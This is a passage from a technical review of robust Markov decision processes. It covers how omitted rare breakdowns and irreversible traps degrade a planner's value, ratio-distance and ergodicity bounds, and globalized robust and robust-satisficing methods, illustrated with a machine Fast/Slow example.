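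A possible repair also helps only if the policy carries it out. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, study planners who must choose a policy from existing records. In machine terms, their main example has two settings for a working machine, one of which breaks it with probability 1/m. It also has two repair procedures, one useless and the other successful with probability 1/T. Suppose the records hold m trials of each setting and T trials of each procedure. In about 13 percent of such datasets, no trial shows a breakdown or a repair, and the planner can only guess. Choosing the dangerous setting lowers the average reward by only about a fraction T/m if the planner also chooses the right repair procedure, but lowers it to 0 if the planner chooses the useless one.

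Their lower bound applies to every learning method. However large m is, some problem of this kind makes the method lose more than half the best average reward with at least a fixed probability. The probability guaranteed by the theorem is at most e^(−9), or about 0.0001, so the theorem establishes an occasional failure that extra records of the working machine cannot remove. Removing it takes records of the broken machine. Zurek and colleagues give an algorithm that needs on the order of the square of the recovery time in trials for each state, up to logarithmic factors. For states that the best policy eventually leaves for good, this number hardly grows as the planner demands more accuracy.

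### How much harm a breakdown does

Up to this point a breakdown has only stopped the income. Suppose it also costs C, perhaps because it damages the building. The machine enters Broken at step t + 1 with probability (1 − q)ᵗq, so the expected discounted cost is

Σ γ^(t+1) (1 − q)ᵗ q C = γqC / (1 − γ(1 − q))

With a breakdown probability of q = 0.0001, a penalty of C = 10,000 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, Fast earns 99.0 before an expected penalty of 98.0, so it is worth about 1, while Slow is worth 80. A planner who omits the breakdown overstates Fast's value by 99, compared with 1 if there were no penalty. The penalty also lowers the value of q at which Slow becomes the better choice, from about 0.0025 to about 0.00002.

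For small q, horizon, repair and harm combine into one expression for the loss per unit of q:

γ/(1 − γ) · [ C + 1/(1 − γ + γρ) ]

The factor in front is the discounted number of chances to break. The bracketed term is the harm from one breakdown, which includes both the penalty and the time out of service. With γ = 0.99 and no repairs, the expression is 99 × (C + 100).

Bounds such as the one from Lobel and Parr assume rewards between 0 and 1, a condition that any problem with bounded rewards can meet by rescaling. Here, that means adding C to every reward and dividing by C + 1. The reward is then 1 for a Fast step, 0.99998 for a Slow step, 0.9999 for a step spent broken, and 0 for the breakdown itself. The advantage of Fast over Slow shrinks to 0.00002 per step. A guarantee that the loss is at most 1 percent of the maximum value then allows a loss of 10,001 in the original units, which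 is about as much as is lost by breaking the machine at the first step.

The bound remains valid when converted back into the original units, but it becomes very loose. For a distance of 0.0002, the tight loss on the rescaled problem is 0.98, which converts to about 9,800, or about 100 times the actual loss of 99. The bound is too large because it allows for the penalty to recur at every later step, whereas the operator incurs it only once. Using the actual range of values, from −10,000 on breaking to 100 while working, gives a bound of 100.

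If C has no limit, no single Lipschitz constant covers every problem. At γ = 0.99, for any constant K per unit of L1 distance, a penalty above K/49.5 makes the value fall faster than K allows. A very small q does not help, because if C = 1/q, the expected penalty approaches 99 as q goes to zero. A small distance from the set therefore limits the loss only if the harm is also limited. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes such a limit, explicitly or implicitly.

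### Choosing among actions with unlisted dangers

These calculations hold the policy fixed and measure the loss from an omitted breakdown. In practice, the omission also influences which policy the planner picks, and a robust planner can be more vulnerable to this than an ordinary one.

Suppose the machine has two fast settings. The planner has good records for the first and allows its breakdown probability q to be anything up to 0.001, though it is really 0.0004. The second breaks the machine with probability 0.01, but nobody has listed that breakdown, so every kernel in U gives it probability zero. A planner who used a nominal q of 0 for both would rate each at 100 and might pick either. The robust planner rates the first at 91.0 and the second at 100, so it picks the second and earns 50.3, when the first would have earned 96. Raising the upper bound on q for the first setting would lower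 its rating further and widen the gap.

The more fast settings there are, the more likely it is that U omits the breakdown for at least one of them. Suppose there are K fast settings, each of which actually breaks the machine with probability 0.01. For each setting independently, there is a 99 percent chance that U has the right q and a 1 percent chance that the breakdown is missing from every kernel in U. A setting with the right q looks worth 50.3, Slow looks worth 80, and a setting with a missing breakdown looks worth 100. The planner therefore runs the machine Slow only if U omits no breakdowns, which has probability 0.99^K.

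| Fast settings K | Probability of picking an unlisted danger | Expected value earned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 79.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 77.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 61.1 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50.3 |

If the true model were in the ambiguity set, extra actions could never lower the robust value. Here they lower the expected true value by more than a third, although the true model is never more than 0.02 from the set. Whenever a breakdown is missing, the central bound guarantees 50.3, and the planner earns exactly that.

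### Two environments that look the same

To see whether a cleverer policy could detect the danger in time, suppose the machine has two fast settings, A and B, and the operator has to use one of them at every step. One setting breaks the machine with probability q and the other never does, but the operator doesn't know which. The two possible environments are only 2q apart in L1 distance.

While the machine works, both environments produce the same observations, and after a breakdown no choice matters. Every policy therefore amounts to a schedule, possibly drawn at random, that uses A for n of the H steps and B for the rest. The machine survives the run with probability (1 − q)ⁿ if A is dangerous and (1 − q)^(H−n) if B is. The sum of these two probabilities is largest when n is 0 or H, and it then equals 1 + (1 − q)^H. Drawing the schedule at random can't raise the sum above that, so in at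 least one environment

probability of survival ≤ (1 + (1 − q)^H) / 2

With q = 0.0001, the operator must accept a breakdown probability of at least 0.5 percent over 100 steps, 32 percent over 10,000 and 50 percent over a million. The operator's best strategy is to choose a setting with a single coin toss and keep it. Alternating between the settings for a million steps would almost certainly break the machine in either environment.

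The standard version of this argument takes q = 1. In the "heaven and hell" example from *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016), one action leads immediately to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and the other to a state that gives 0 forever. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/2 over T steps, even if it knows everything else about the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar pair of environments, credited to Hutter (2005), in which every policy has regret that grows linearly with time in at least one. Because regret that grows more slowly than T is provably impossible in general when one bad action can trap the learner permanently, *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* assumes that the learner can request extra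 information.

Some positive results avoid these lower bounds by defining regret relative to the best policy from the learner's current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a learner that has entered hell counts as successful under this definition, because every action there is equally good.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that meet that standard in every environment a computer could simulate, meaning that their value converges to the best still attainable. If near-maximal reward forever is out of reach, such an agent has to keep trying everything, infinitely often. An event with at least some fixed chance on each of infinitely many tries happens with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues conclude that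 any event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible. This is the qH calculation with H infinite. The result depends on requiring near-optimal behaviour in every computable environment, and an operator who settles for running the machine Slow does not require that.

Letting an agent ask for help in a limited number of situations doesn't generally remove the difficulty. Plaut, Zhu and Russell let an agent face T situations and ask a mentor for the safe action in some of them. They divide the situations into f groups, so that the agent learns nothing about one group from answers about another, and each wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability up to about 1/(2f). If f = T, even an agent that is always wrong survives with probability of about 61 percent or more. But if f is much smaller than T and much larger than the number of questions,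 the agent almost surely fails, even though the mentor's policy is perfectly safe. With a million situations, 10,000 groups and 1,000 questions, the agent survives less than one time in 10,000. Their positive results require the mentor's policy to come from a class simple enough to learn.

If the operator can also run the machine Slow and knows that Slow never breaks it, the loss is at most 20 percent in either environment, for any q and H. When q = 0.0001, tossing a coin between A and B earns more on average than Slow in runs of up to about 11,300 steps, and less in longer runs. Published guarantees for learning under unknown safety constraints rely on similar knowledge of a safe option. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe two that assume the agent starts with a policy that meets the constraints with a margin, and that it observes the safety costs and gets periodic resets.

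A record without breakdowns can't provide this knowledge for Slow, just as it couldn't for Fast. Even a million Slow steps without a breakdown can't rule out, at the 95 percent confidence level, a risk high enough that the machine would probably break during the next million steps.

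## Bounds that hold without discounting

A planner can't tell from a clean log that a transition is impossible, but may know it from how the system works. For example, a lift on the third floor can go next only to the second or the fourth, however uncertain the probabilities are. The loss from a small model error stays bounded as the horizon grows if the planner has this kind of knowledge, or if the system's starting state soon stops affecting its behavior. Without either condition, the long-run average reward can jump, as it does for the machine when q rises from zero.

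### A state with two exits

Suppose a system waits in one state and at each step leaves for a good absorbing state with probability p or for a bad one with probability q. The length of the wait has no effect on the long-run average. Only the exit matters, and the system ends badly with probability

q / (p + q)

Let p = 0.0001, and let q = 0 in the model. In the last column of the table, the process stops with probability 0.01 at each step, which is equivalent to discounting at γ = 0.99.

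| True q | L1 distance from the model | Ends badly | Ends badly before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 91% | 8.9% |

A new exit matters once its probability is comparable to that of the existing exits. Discounting gives every state an extra exit with probability 1 − γ, so a new transition much rarer than that has little effect, which is why the simulation lemma works whether or not the model included the transition. Without discounting, the new exit's probability q only has to be comparable to the existing exit's probability p, which can be arbitrarily small. Setting q = p makes the error one half at an L1 distance of only 2p, so no bound that depends only on L1 distance and shrinks to zero with it can cover all such problems.

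For any fixed positive p, the probability of a bad ending goes to zero as q does. Like the machine's average reward, it jumps only when the model has no way out, which here requires p to be zero too. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, shows the same jump when the aim is to visit a state infinitely often. Adding one transition of probability ε raises the probability of success from 0 to 1, however small ε is.

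### Relative errors

These examples suggest measuring relative errors instead of absolute ones. The ratio distance between two kernels P* and P is

δ = max over s, a and s' of [ the larger of P*(s'|s,a) / P(s'|s,a) and P(s'|s,a) / P*(s'|s,a) ] − 1

The maximum runs over the transitions that have positive probability in at least one of the kernels. If a probability is 0.00011 in one kernel and 0.0001 in the other, the relative error is 0.1. If a transition is possible in only one of them, δ is infinite. Unlike L1 distances, ratio distances don't obey the triangle inequality. The distance from a probability of 1 percent to 2 percent is 1, and from 2 to 5 percent it is 1.5, but from 1 to 5 percent it is 4. The factors 1 + δ multiply instead, which in this example gives 2 × 2.5 = 5.

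Eilon Solan proved in 2003 that small ratio distances cause small changes in value at every discount factor, and Chatterjee extended the proof to discount factors that vary by state. Pérez's lecture notes *Partially Known MDPs* (2021) present the argument in the MDP setting. The argument starts from Freidlin and Wentzell's formula for the probability that a system leaves a group of states through a particular exit.

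Under a fixed stationary policy, exit probabilities can be computed by drawing one arrow from each state in the group to a possible next state, in every way that forms no loop. Each drawing's weight is the product of its arrows' probabilities. The probability of a given exit is the total weight of the drawings whose arrows lead from the start to that exit, divided by the total weight of all the loop-free drawings. In the two-exit example, the waiting state has an arrow to the good state with weight p, an arrow to the bad state with weight q, and an arrow back to itself, which is excluded because it is a loop. The probability of exiting to the bad state is therefore q/(p + q), as before.

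A discounted value can be expressed through exit probabilities if the process stops with probability 1 − γ at each step and each state has its own exit for stopping there. The probability of stopping in state s is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted number of visits to s. The sum of the rewards weighted by these probabilities is the normalised value (1 − γ)V, which lies between 0 and 1. This value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities. Both have nonnegative coefficients, and each term contains at most one transition probability per state, so at most |S| in total.

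Now replace P with P*. Each probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + δ, so each product changes by a factor of at most (1 + δ)^|S|, and so does a sum of such products. At worst the numerator falls by this factor and the denominator rises by it, which gives

V(π, P*) ≥ V(π, P) / (1 + δ)^(2|S|)

The argument needs nonnegative coefficients. Solving the value equations with Cramer's rule also gives a ratio of polynomials, but some coefficients may be negative, and subtraction can magnify a relative error. If 100 rises by 1 percent and 99 falls by 1 percent, the difference grows from 1 to 2.99.

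The factor (1 + δ)^(2|S|) doesn't contain γ. A stationary policy's average reward is the limit of (1 − γ)V as γ approaches 1, so the same inequality holds for the average. Write g for the average reward and g_U for the robust policy's worst-case average over U, and let δ be the ratio distance from P* to the nearest kernel in U. If the robust policy is stationary, then

g(π_U, P*) ≥ g_U / (1 + δ)^(2|S|)

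Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, one can apply the same argument to the shortfall, 1 − g, which is the average of 1 minus the reward:

1 − g(π_U, P*) ≤ (1 + δ)^(2|S|) · (1 − g_U)

The second form is much tighter when the policy is close to perfect. Suppose a mechanic repairs the broken machine with probability 0.01 per step and Fast breaks it with probability 0.0001, so that Fast averages 0.990. If both probabilities may be off by 10 percent, the factor is 1.1⁴ = 1.46. The bound on the reward then guarantees an average of only 0.68, while the bound on the shortfall guarantees 0.9855. The true average is at least 0.988. If the shortfall is zero in the model, it is zero in every kernel with the same support.

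### The price in states and data

The bound depends on the number of states instead of the horizon, and that number appears in an exponent. With a relative error of 1 percent, the factor is 1.04 for two states and 7.3 for a hundred. Only states where the model is wrong count towards the exponent, because arrows out of the other states have the same weight under both kernels.

Some growth with the number of states is unavoidable. Suppose a walk along positions 0 to 100 starts at 50, moves one position up or down at each step, and ends on reaching 0 or 100. If both directions are equally likely, the walk ends at 100 half the time. If the probability of moving up is 0.51, it ends there 88 percent of the time. The relative error is 2 percent, but it favors upward moves at all 99 interior positions. Chatterjee uses a chain with absorbing ends to show that, for small errors, the difference in value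 can grow in proportion to the number of states.

Pérez's main theorem overstates the dependence because it uses a deliberately crude estimate of the factor. To keep the normalised value within ε, the theorem requires δ to be at most ε/(4e^(2|S|)), which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² for ten states and ε = 0.01. With the factor itself, from the same proof, δ ≤ 0.0005 is enough in the same case when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

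Estimating a rare event's probability with small relative error also takes a lot of data. For a probability of 0.0001, getting the standard error down to 10 percent of that value takes about a million trials. When the planner's probability is far too low, the ratio bound can be nearly useless. The factory machine breaks with probability 0.01, but the nearest kernel in the set has 0.001, so δ = 9. Only one state's transitions are wrong, so the factor is 10² = 100, and the ratio bound guarantees a discounted value of 0.9, compared with 43.9 for the L1 bound.

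Dividing an absolute error by the smallest positive probability, η, converts it into a relative error. Chatterjee takes η from one of the models, but it has to be the smallest positive probability across both. If a probability is 0.1 in one model and 0.05 in the other, the ratio distance is 1, but dividing the difference by 0.1 gives only 0.5.

### Does the same policy stay good?

The inequalities above compare one policy's values under two kernels. A single planner with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. Each policy's average reward varies continuously with the kernel as long as the kernel's support stays fixed, so the best policy for the model remains nearly the best under nearby kernels with the same support.

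Chatterjee gives an explicit threshold for winning conditions such as visiting a state infinitely often. For example, in a problem with two states and a smallest positive probability of 0.0001, a policy that maximises the probability of winning in one model comes within 0.1 of the maximum in any model with the same support whose probabilities differ by at most about 0.0000006. The result also covers games in which two players take turns.

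When players move simultaneously, nobody has shown whether one strategy can be near-optimal in all games with similar transition probabilities. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, restates Solan's theorem that long-run values converge as the transition probabilities do, provided that transitions impossible in the limiting game are also impossible in the nearby games. But the theorem allows the near-optimal strategies and the minimum horizon to differ between nearby games. The argument for a single planner doesn't carry over, because near-optimal play in simultaneous-move games may have to depend on the whole history, which leaves infinitely many strategies to consider.

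### Robust policies for the average reward

The bound on g(π_U, P*) assumed a stationary robust policy. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that one exists for every compact (s,a)-rectangular set, even when no kernel attains the worst-case average. If the set is a polytope, nature can choose among only its finitely many corners, and the problem becomes a turn-based game for which the result has been known since 1969. For any other compact set, they pick a kernel for each of the finitely many deterministic policies that brings the policy's average within ε of its worst case, and build a polytope from these kernels. The best policy against the polytope is within ε of the best against the original set. Letting nature vary the kernel over time, or choose it in response to past events, doesn't lower the robust average.

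For s-rectangular sets the situation is worse. An optimal policy may not exist, and where one does, it may need memory.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also study policies that remain optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1, which suit a patient planner with no particular γ in mind. Even with (s,a)-rectangular sets, such a policy may not exist, because the best choice can keep switching as γ rises. One exists for sets built from the common distances, including KL and Wasserstein. For any compact (s,a)-rectangular set, some stationary policy comes within any chosen tolerance of optimal once γ is close enough to 1, and that policy also has the best worst-case average.

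### Constant support

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, restore the existence of a worst-case kernel with the constant-support assumption, under which all kernels in the set share the same possible transitions. This assumption, described earlier as graph preservation, also simplifies the computation.

Without it, a worst kernel may not exist, as in the earlier example from Grand-Clément and colleagues. Meggendorfer and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the system reaches a goal with probability p per step and a sink with probability p². The planner wants to keep the system away from the goal, so nature wants it to get there. The probability of reaching it is

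p / (p + p²) = 1 / (1 + p)

for positive p but zero at p = 0, so nature can get as close to 1 as it likes without ever reaching it, and has no optimal policy.

If an ambiguity set is closed and has constant support, every possible transition has a positive minimum probability. The value is therefore continuous over the whole set, and a worst kernel exists. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the agent and the adversary then both have optimal policies that are deterministic and need no memory, for average reward and for total undiscounted reward.

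Assuming constant support also makes the computation more reliable. Value iteration for undiscounted problems can stop changing while still far from the answer, typically because the system can circle through some states forever without earning anything. Under this assumption, the same states form these loops in every model in the ambiguity set, so an algorithm can find the loops in advance and replace each with a single state. It can then compute upper and lower bounds that converge on the true robust value. An implementation of this method solves problems with a million states in under a minute.

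Chatterjee argues that planners often know the support, because a system's design shows which variables an action can change. But the guarantee also needs the true kernel P* to have the same support as the kernels in U, which constant support within U does not ensure. If the system can break down and nobody included that transition in the support, δ is infinite.

In *Missingness-MDPs*, Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026) study a planner who knows how the system moves but not how often its sensors fail to report each reading. The planner estimates these frequencies from recorded data and plans with the estimates. To prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal, they use a continuity lemma from Meggendorfer and colleagues, which requires the estimated and true models to allow exactly the same observations.

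Records alone can't confirm this, however long they are, so Wendland and colleagues assume a known lower limit on every positive probability. For example, if the operator knows that a breakdown on a Fast step is either impossible or has probability at least 0.0001, then 30,000 Fast steps without one rule out breakdowns on Fast steps at the 95 percent level.

Wendland and colleagues probably don't need this condition, because they discount future rewards. The simulation lemma would bound the loss as long as the policy specifies an action after an observation that the estimated model rules out. In their experiments, they avoid zero estimates by adding a small constant to every count.

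### Making every transition possible

If every transition has probability at least ε > 0 in every kernel, then all the kernels have the same support and δ is finite. Adding a small constant to every transition probability ensures this, but in an undiscounted problem it can also remove the difficulty that the planner set out to solve.

If every transition is possible, every state is reachable from every other under every policy, and no state is absorbing. A system that runs forever then visits each state infinitely often. Every policy therefore reaches a goal eventually with probability 1, and no policy can avoid a trap forever. In Chatterjee's example, adding one transition changes a probability from 0 to 1.

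The average reward then depends on the ratio of the constants the operator chose, which carries no information about the machine. Suppose the operator's model has no breakdowns or repairs, and the operator gives each a probability of ε. Fast then averages one half for every positive ε. If the operator instead makes repairs twice as likely as breakdowns, Fast averages two thirds.

### Systems that forget where they started

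Kara and colleagues derive a bound without assuming shared support. They let the set of possible next states change and instead restrict how long the starting state can matter.

They first show that the conditions Kara and Yüksel used to prove convergence for discounted costs do not guarantee it for average costs. The earlier example of a point that drifts by 1/n per step meets all these conditions, but its average cost jumps.

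To fix this, they assume uniform ergodicity. Under every stationary policy, the distribution of the state must approach a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the starting point, and the rate must be the same for all policies and for both the true and approximate kernels. For a long enough horizon t, the average cost over t steps is then close to the infinite-horizon average in every model at once. With t fixed, the problem has a finite horizon, and the t-step costs converge as the models do. The drifting point violates the assumption because t has to be much larger than n, so no single t works for every n.

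Under this assumption and mild continuity conditions, the optimal average cost and the true cost of a policy designed for the wrong model both converge. The second result holds for any stationary policy that is optimal for the wrong model when the kernels converge in L1. When they converge only weakly, the policy must satisfy the average-cost Bellman equation in every state, much as in the discounted case.

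These theorems give no rate, but for finitely many states the exact formula for discounted values has an average-reward counterpart that does. Suppose the policy's average reward in the model P is the same from every starting state, and let h be its bias function there. Let μ(s) be the long-run fraction of time that the policy spends in s under P*. Then

g(π, P*) − g(π, P) = Σ μ(s) Σ [P*(s'|s) − P(s'|s)] h(s')

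The difference is therefore at most d/2 times the span of h. Suppose that after m steps in the model, the state distributions from any two starting points overlap by at least half. The effect of the starting point then halves at least every m steps, which limits the span to 2m and the loss to

m · d

For the machine with a repair probability of 0.01 and no breakdowns in the model, m is 69. If Fast really breaks the machine with probability 0.0001, then d = 0.0002 and the bound is 0.014, compared with an actual loss of 0.0099. This bound doesn't require the kernels to share a support, and the planner can calculate m from the model.

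Ergodicity of this kind rules out any trap that some policy can avoid. Suppose Broken is absorbing. A machine that starts there stays there, so its long-run distribution puts all the probability on Broken. If the starting point doesn't matter, a machine that starts in Working must end up in Broken too, whatever the policy. But Slow never breaks the machine, so the assumption fails. If no policy can avoid the trap, the assumption can hold, but then every policy that ignores the past has the same long-run average.

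Kara and colleagues assume that both the true system and the models are ergodic, which amounts to assuming that the true system recovers from any mistake within a fixed time. The bound m·d requires only the model to be ergodic, but if the true system is not, d can be large enough to make the bound useless. For example, if the model has a repair probability of 0.01 and the real machine is never repaired, d is at least 0.02 and m·d is about 1.4, while the average reward cannot fall by more than 1.

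## Policies designed to lose value gradually outside the set

An ordinary robust planner optimises against the kernels in U without accounting for losses outside it. The simulation lemma bounds those losses, but the bound is the same for every policy, so it doesn't help the planner select a policy whose value falls slowly. Several methods include the rate of decline in the optimisation, so the planner can give up some guaranteed value inside the set for a smaller loss outside it.

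### A promise with a slope

Aharon Ben-Tal and co-authors introduced globalized robust optimization, which uses an inner and an outer set. As Li and Xing (2022), in *Globalized Distributionally Robust Optimization Based on Samples*, explain, a decision must satisfy each constraint for every parameter in the inner set. For parameters that are only in the outer set it may violate the constraint, by an amount that depends on the distance to the inner set. If the allowance is a constant θ times that distance, the requirement on a policy is

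V(π, P) ≥ τ − θ · dist(P, U) for every P in the outer set

Here τ is the promised value inside U, and dist(P, U) is the value d would take if P were the true model. Setting θ to zero gives the ordinary robust problem over the outer set. Any robust policy meets the requirement with τ = V_U and θ = 4,950, the constant from the classical simulation lemma at γ = 0.99. The method is useful when the planner asks for a smaller θ.

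In the machine example, let U contain the kernels with q up to 0.001, and let the outer set allow any q. Running Fast at every step meets a promise of 91.0, but only with θ of about 4,100. Suppose the operator requires θ = 2,000. At q ≈ 0.0025, Fast and Slow are both worth 80, and no policy can earn more. That kernel is 0.00305 from U, so the promise can be at most 80 + 2,000 × 0.00305 = 86.1. Choosing Fast at random in 58 percent of steps achieves this maximum, which is 4.9 below the promise for always running Fast. If q is actually 0.01, the randomized policy earns 58.2, compared with 50.3 for always running Fast and 80 for always running Slow.

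Li and Xing describe a similar, distributional formulation from earlier work. It has an inner set of distributions in the "normal range" and an outer set of "physically possible" ones. The allowed violation of an expected-value constraint grows with a distribution's distance from the inner set.

Li and Xing's own two models measure how far outcomes, rather than distributions, lie from a core set that contains the main samples. The first subtracts a penalty proportional to this distance from the cost of each outcome outside the core, then minimises the worst expected value of the result. The second leaves the costs unchanged and allows only distributions under which the expected distance from the core is below a limit. When the costs are piecewise linear in the uncertain quantity and the sets are suitable, Li and Xing turn both models into semidefinite programs, which standard solvers can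 handle.

The first model makes a planner less cautious about outliers. If a breakdown causes a loss of 100 and lies outside the core at a penalty of 60, the planner counts the loss as 40. Li and Xing justify this by arguing that outcomes outside the core are extremely unlikely, since the core contains the samples. This argument is weak when the concern is a breakdown absent from the samples.

The same requirement can be applied to a stochastic game, where the actions of several players together determine the next state. A player wants one strategy whose guaranteed payoff, against any play by the others, falls gradually as the game departs from the model. With discounting, every strategy has this property. For any fixed play by the others, the simulation lemma limits the change in payoff to Loss(d), so the guaranteed payoff also changes by at most Loss(d). Without discounting, it is not known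 whether such a near-optimal strategy exists for simultaneous-move games.

### Fixing the target and minimising the slope

Robust satisficing reverses the roles of the two numbers. In *Robust Satisficing* (2023), Long, Sim and Zhou let the planner name an acceptable target and then look for the decision that stays closest to it as the true distribution moves away from the empirical one. For a policy and a nominal kernel P̂, the problem is

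minimise α subject to V(π, P) ≥ τ − α · dist(P, P̂) for every P

The smallest α measures how fragile the target is. The distance is now measured from a single kernel, so there is no radius to choose. A manager may also find a target return easier to state than a radius in L1 or Wasserstein distance. Long, Sim and Zhou tested Wasserstein versions on a portfolio problem and a lot-sizing problem and reported better performance on new data by a variety of measures.

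For the machine with a nominal q of 0, only Fast meets a target of 100, and its α is 4,950. Slow meets a target of 80 with α = 0. With a target of 90, every policy falls at least 10 short at q ≈ 0.0025, where none earns more than 80. That q is a distance of 0.00505 from the nominal model, so α must be at least 10/0.00505 = 1,980. A policy that chooses Fast with probability 4/7 at each step, and Slow otherwise, attains this minimum. It earns 91.4 if the machine never breaks and 58.4 if q is 0.01, where the guarantee is 50.4.

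### Satisficing in a Markov decision process

*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to sequential decisions without softening the return. It starts from the linear program for an ordinary MDP whose variables are visit counts rather than state values. The variable u(s,a) is the planned discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The program maximises Σ r(s,a) u(s,a) subject to a flow constraint for each state, which prevents planned visits to s from exceeding planned arrivals, including the probability b(s) of starting there. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability proportional to u(s,a).

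Ruan and colleagues turn the return into a fixed requirement and let the flow constraints give way:

minimise Σ w(s) k(s)

subject to Σ u(s,a) ≤ b(s) + γ Σ P(s|s',a') u(s',a') + k(s) · dist(P, P̂) for every s and every P,

Σ r(s,a) u(s,a) ≥ τ, with u and k nonnegative

In the flow constraint, the sum on the left is over a and the sum on the right is over s' and a'. The weights w(s) are usually all 1. If P equals P̂, the extra term vanishes and the plan is feasible, so the policy earns at least τ. For any other P, the plan may include more visits to s than are possible under P, and k(s) is the rate at which this excess may grow with the distance. The highest feasible τ is the best return under P̂, and at that target the program gives an ordinary optimal policy for P̂.

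The target constraint uses planned visits, so it doesn't show what the policy earns under the true kernel. That takes another step. Let v*(s) be the policy's value from state s under P*, and write r(s) and P*(s'|s) for the averages over the actions that the policy takes in s. The value equation gives r(s) = v*(s) − γ Σ P*(s'|s) v*(s'). Multiplying by the planned visits to s, x(s) = Σ u(s,a), and summing over all states gives

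τ ≤ Σ x(s) r(s) = Σ v*(s) [ x(s) − γ Σ P*(s|s') x(s') ]

The flow constraint limits each bracket to b(s) + k(s) · dist(P*, P̂). Since Σ b(s) v*(s) is the policy's true return and no value is negative,

V(π, P*) ≥ τ − dist(P*, P̂) · Σ k(s) v*(s)

The true return therefore falls gradually, at a rate that weights each state's violation by the state's value v*(s). Unwarranted visits to Working lower the return substantially, while unwarranted visits to a state with no value, such as Broken, don't lower it at all. Equal weights w(s) ignore this difference. The planner can't set w(s) to v*(s), because those values depend on the policy and on the unknown kernel. Replacing every v*(s) by 1/(1 − γ) gives a slope that the planner can calculate, Σ k(s)/(1 − γ).

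In the machine example, suppose first that the planner allows every kernel, as the program does, and measures distance by the largest L1 difference. Slow could then be as likely to break the machine as Fast. Since Fast earns more for each step at risk, the program's solution is Fast at every target, and lowering the target from 100 to 90 changes only the guarantee.

If the planner instead restricts P to kernels in which Slow is safe, the target does affect the policy:

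| Target | Share of Fast steps | Violation rate k in Working | Return if q is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 0 | 80 |
| 85 | 25% | 12.4 | 68.1 |
| 90 | 50% | 24.8 | 60.2 |
| 95 | 75% | 37.1 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 100% | 49.5 | 50.3 |

The bound is exact in every row. With a target of 90, for example, it gives 90 − 0.02 × 24.75 × 60.2 = 60.2. The protection comes from the knowledge that Slow is safe, which the planner had to supply.

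### Tests on contaminated kernels

Ruan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary MDPs, robust MDPs with L1 sets and distributionally robust MDPs with Wasserstein sets. They used three small problems with γ = 0.85: RiverSwim with ten states, a machine-replacement problem with ten states, and a grid of two rows and twelve columns.

One experiment estimated the kernel from samples of 10 to 140 observed transitions and from one much larger sample, then evaluated the resulting policies on 5,000 new trajectories of 100 steps. Cross-validation chose the targets and radii. In most cases on RiverSwim, satisficing had the best average and the best low percentiles.

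The other experiment is closer to the question of a truth outside the set. The planner received a correct kernel, and Ruan and colleagues then ran the policy in 1,000 contaminated versions of it. They report each method's predicted return and the median difference between the realised and predicted returns. Adding the two gives the median realised return. For RiverSwim, where rewards exceed 1, the results were:

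| Method | Predicted return | Median realised return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Satisficing, target 90% of optimum | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Satisficing, target 50% of optimum | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Robust, L1 radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust, L1 radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.3 | 41.0 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein, radius 1.5 | 17.3 | 53.2 |

The predictions range from 11.3 to 58.6, but the realised medians all lie between 52.9 and 54.3, or between 52.2 and 53.7 on the grid. The benefit of satisficing was a more realistic promised value. Its target of 52.7 was close to what the policy usually earned, whereas the robust value of 11.3 was far below it. But the ordinary policy had a median of 54.2, so it would also have reached 52.7 in more than half of the contaminated kernels. A planner could therefore have made the same promise without satisficing, by solving the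 ordinary MDP and promising 90 percent of its value.

Ruan and colleagues also plot the differences against the amount of contamination. Satisficing policies with targets of 80 and 85 percent nearly always achieved their promised returns, even far from the original kernel, while robust policies with radii of 0.05 and 0.1 often fell short. Those radii are so small that the promised returns were probably higher for the robust policies than for the satisficing ones, which would make them harder to achieve. None of the three problems contains a trap like Broken, so the experiments don't show how the method performs when there is a rare permanent loss.

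The program is also harder to solve than a robust MDP, because step-by-step methods don't yet apply to it. With 17 states and 17 actions, a commercial solver took about 550 seconds. A specialised algorithm by Ruan and colleagues reached a solution within 5 percent of the solver's objective in about 9 seconds, roughly the time the solver needed for a robust MDP of the same size.

### When satisficing is ordinary robustness

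Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, argue that satisficing usually adds less than it appears to. They prove that some optimal satisficing decision is also an ordinary robust decision for some radius under common assumptions: the decision set is convex and compact, the cost is convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain parameter, and the distance is convex. If the cost is strictly concave in the parameter, every satisficing decision is a robust one.

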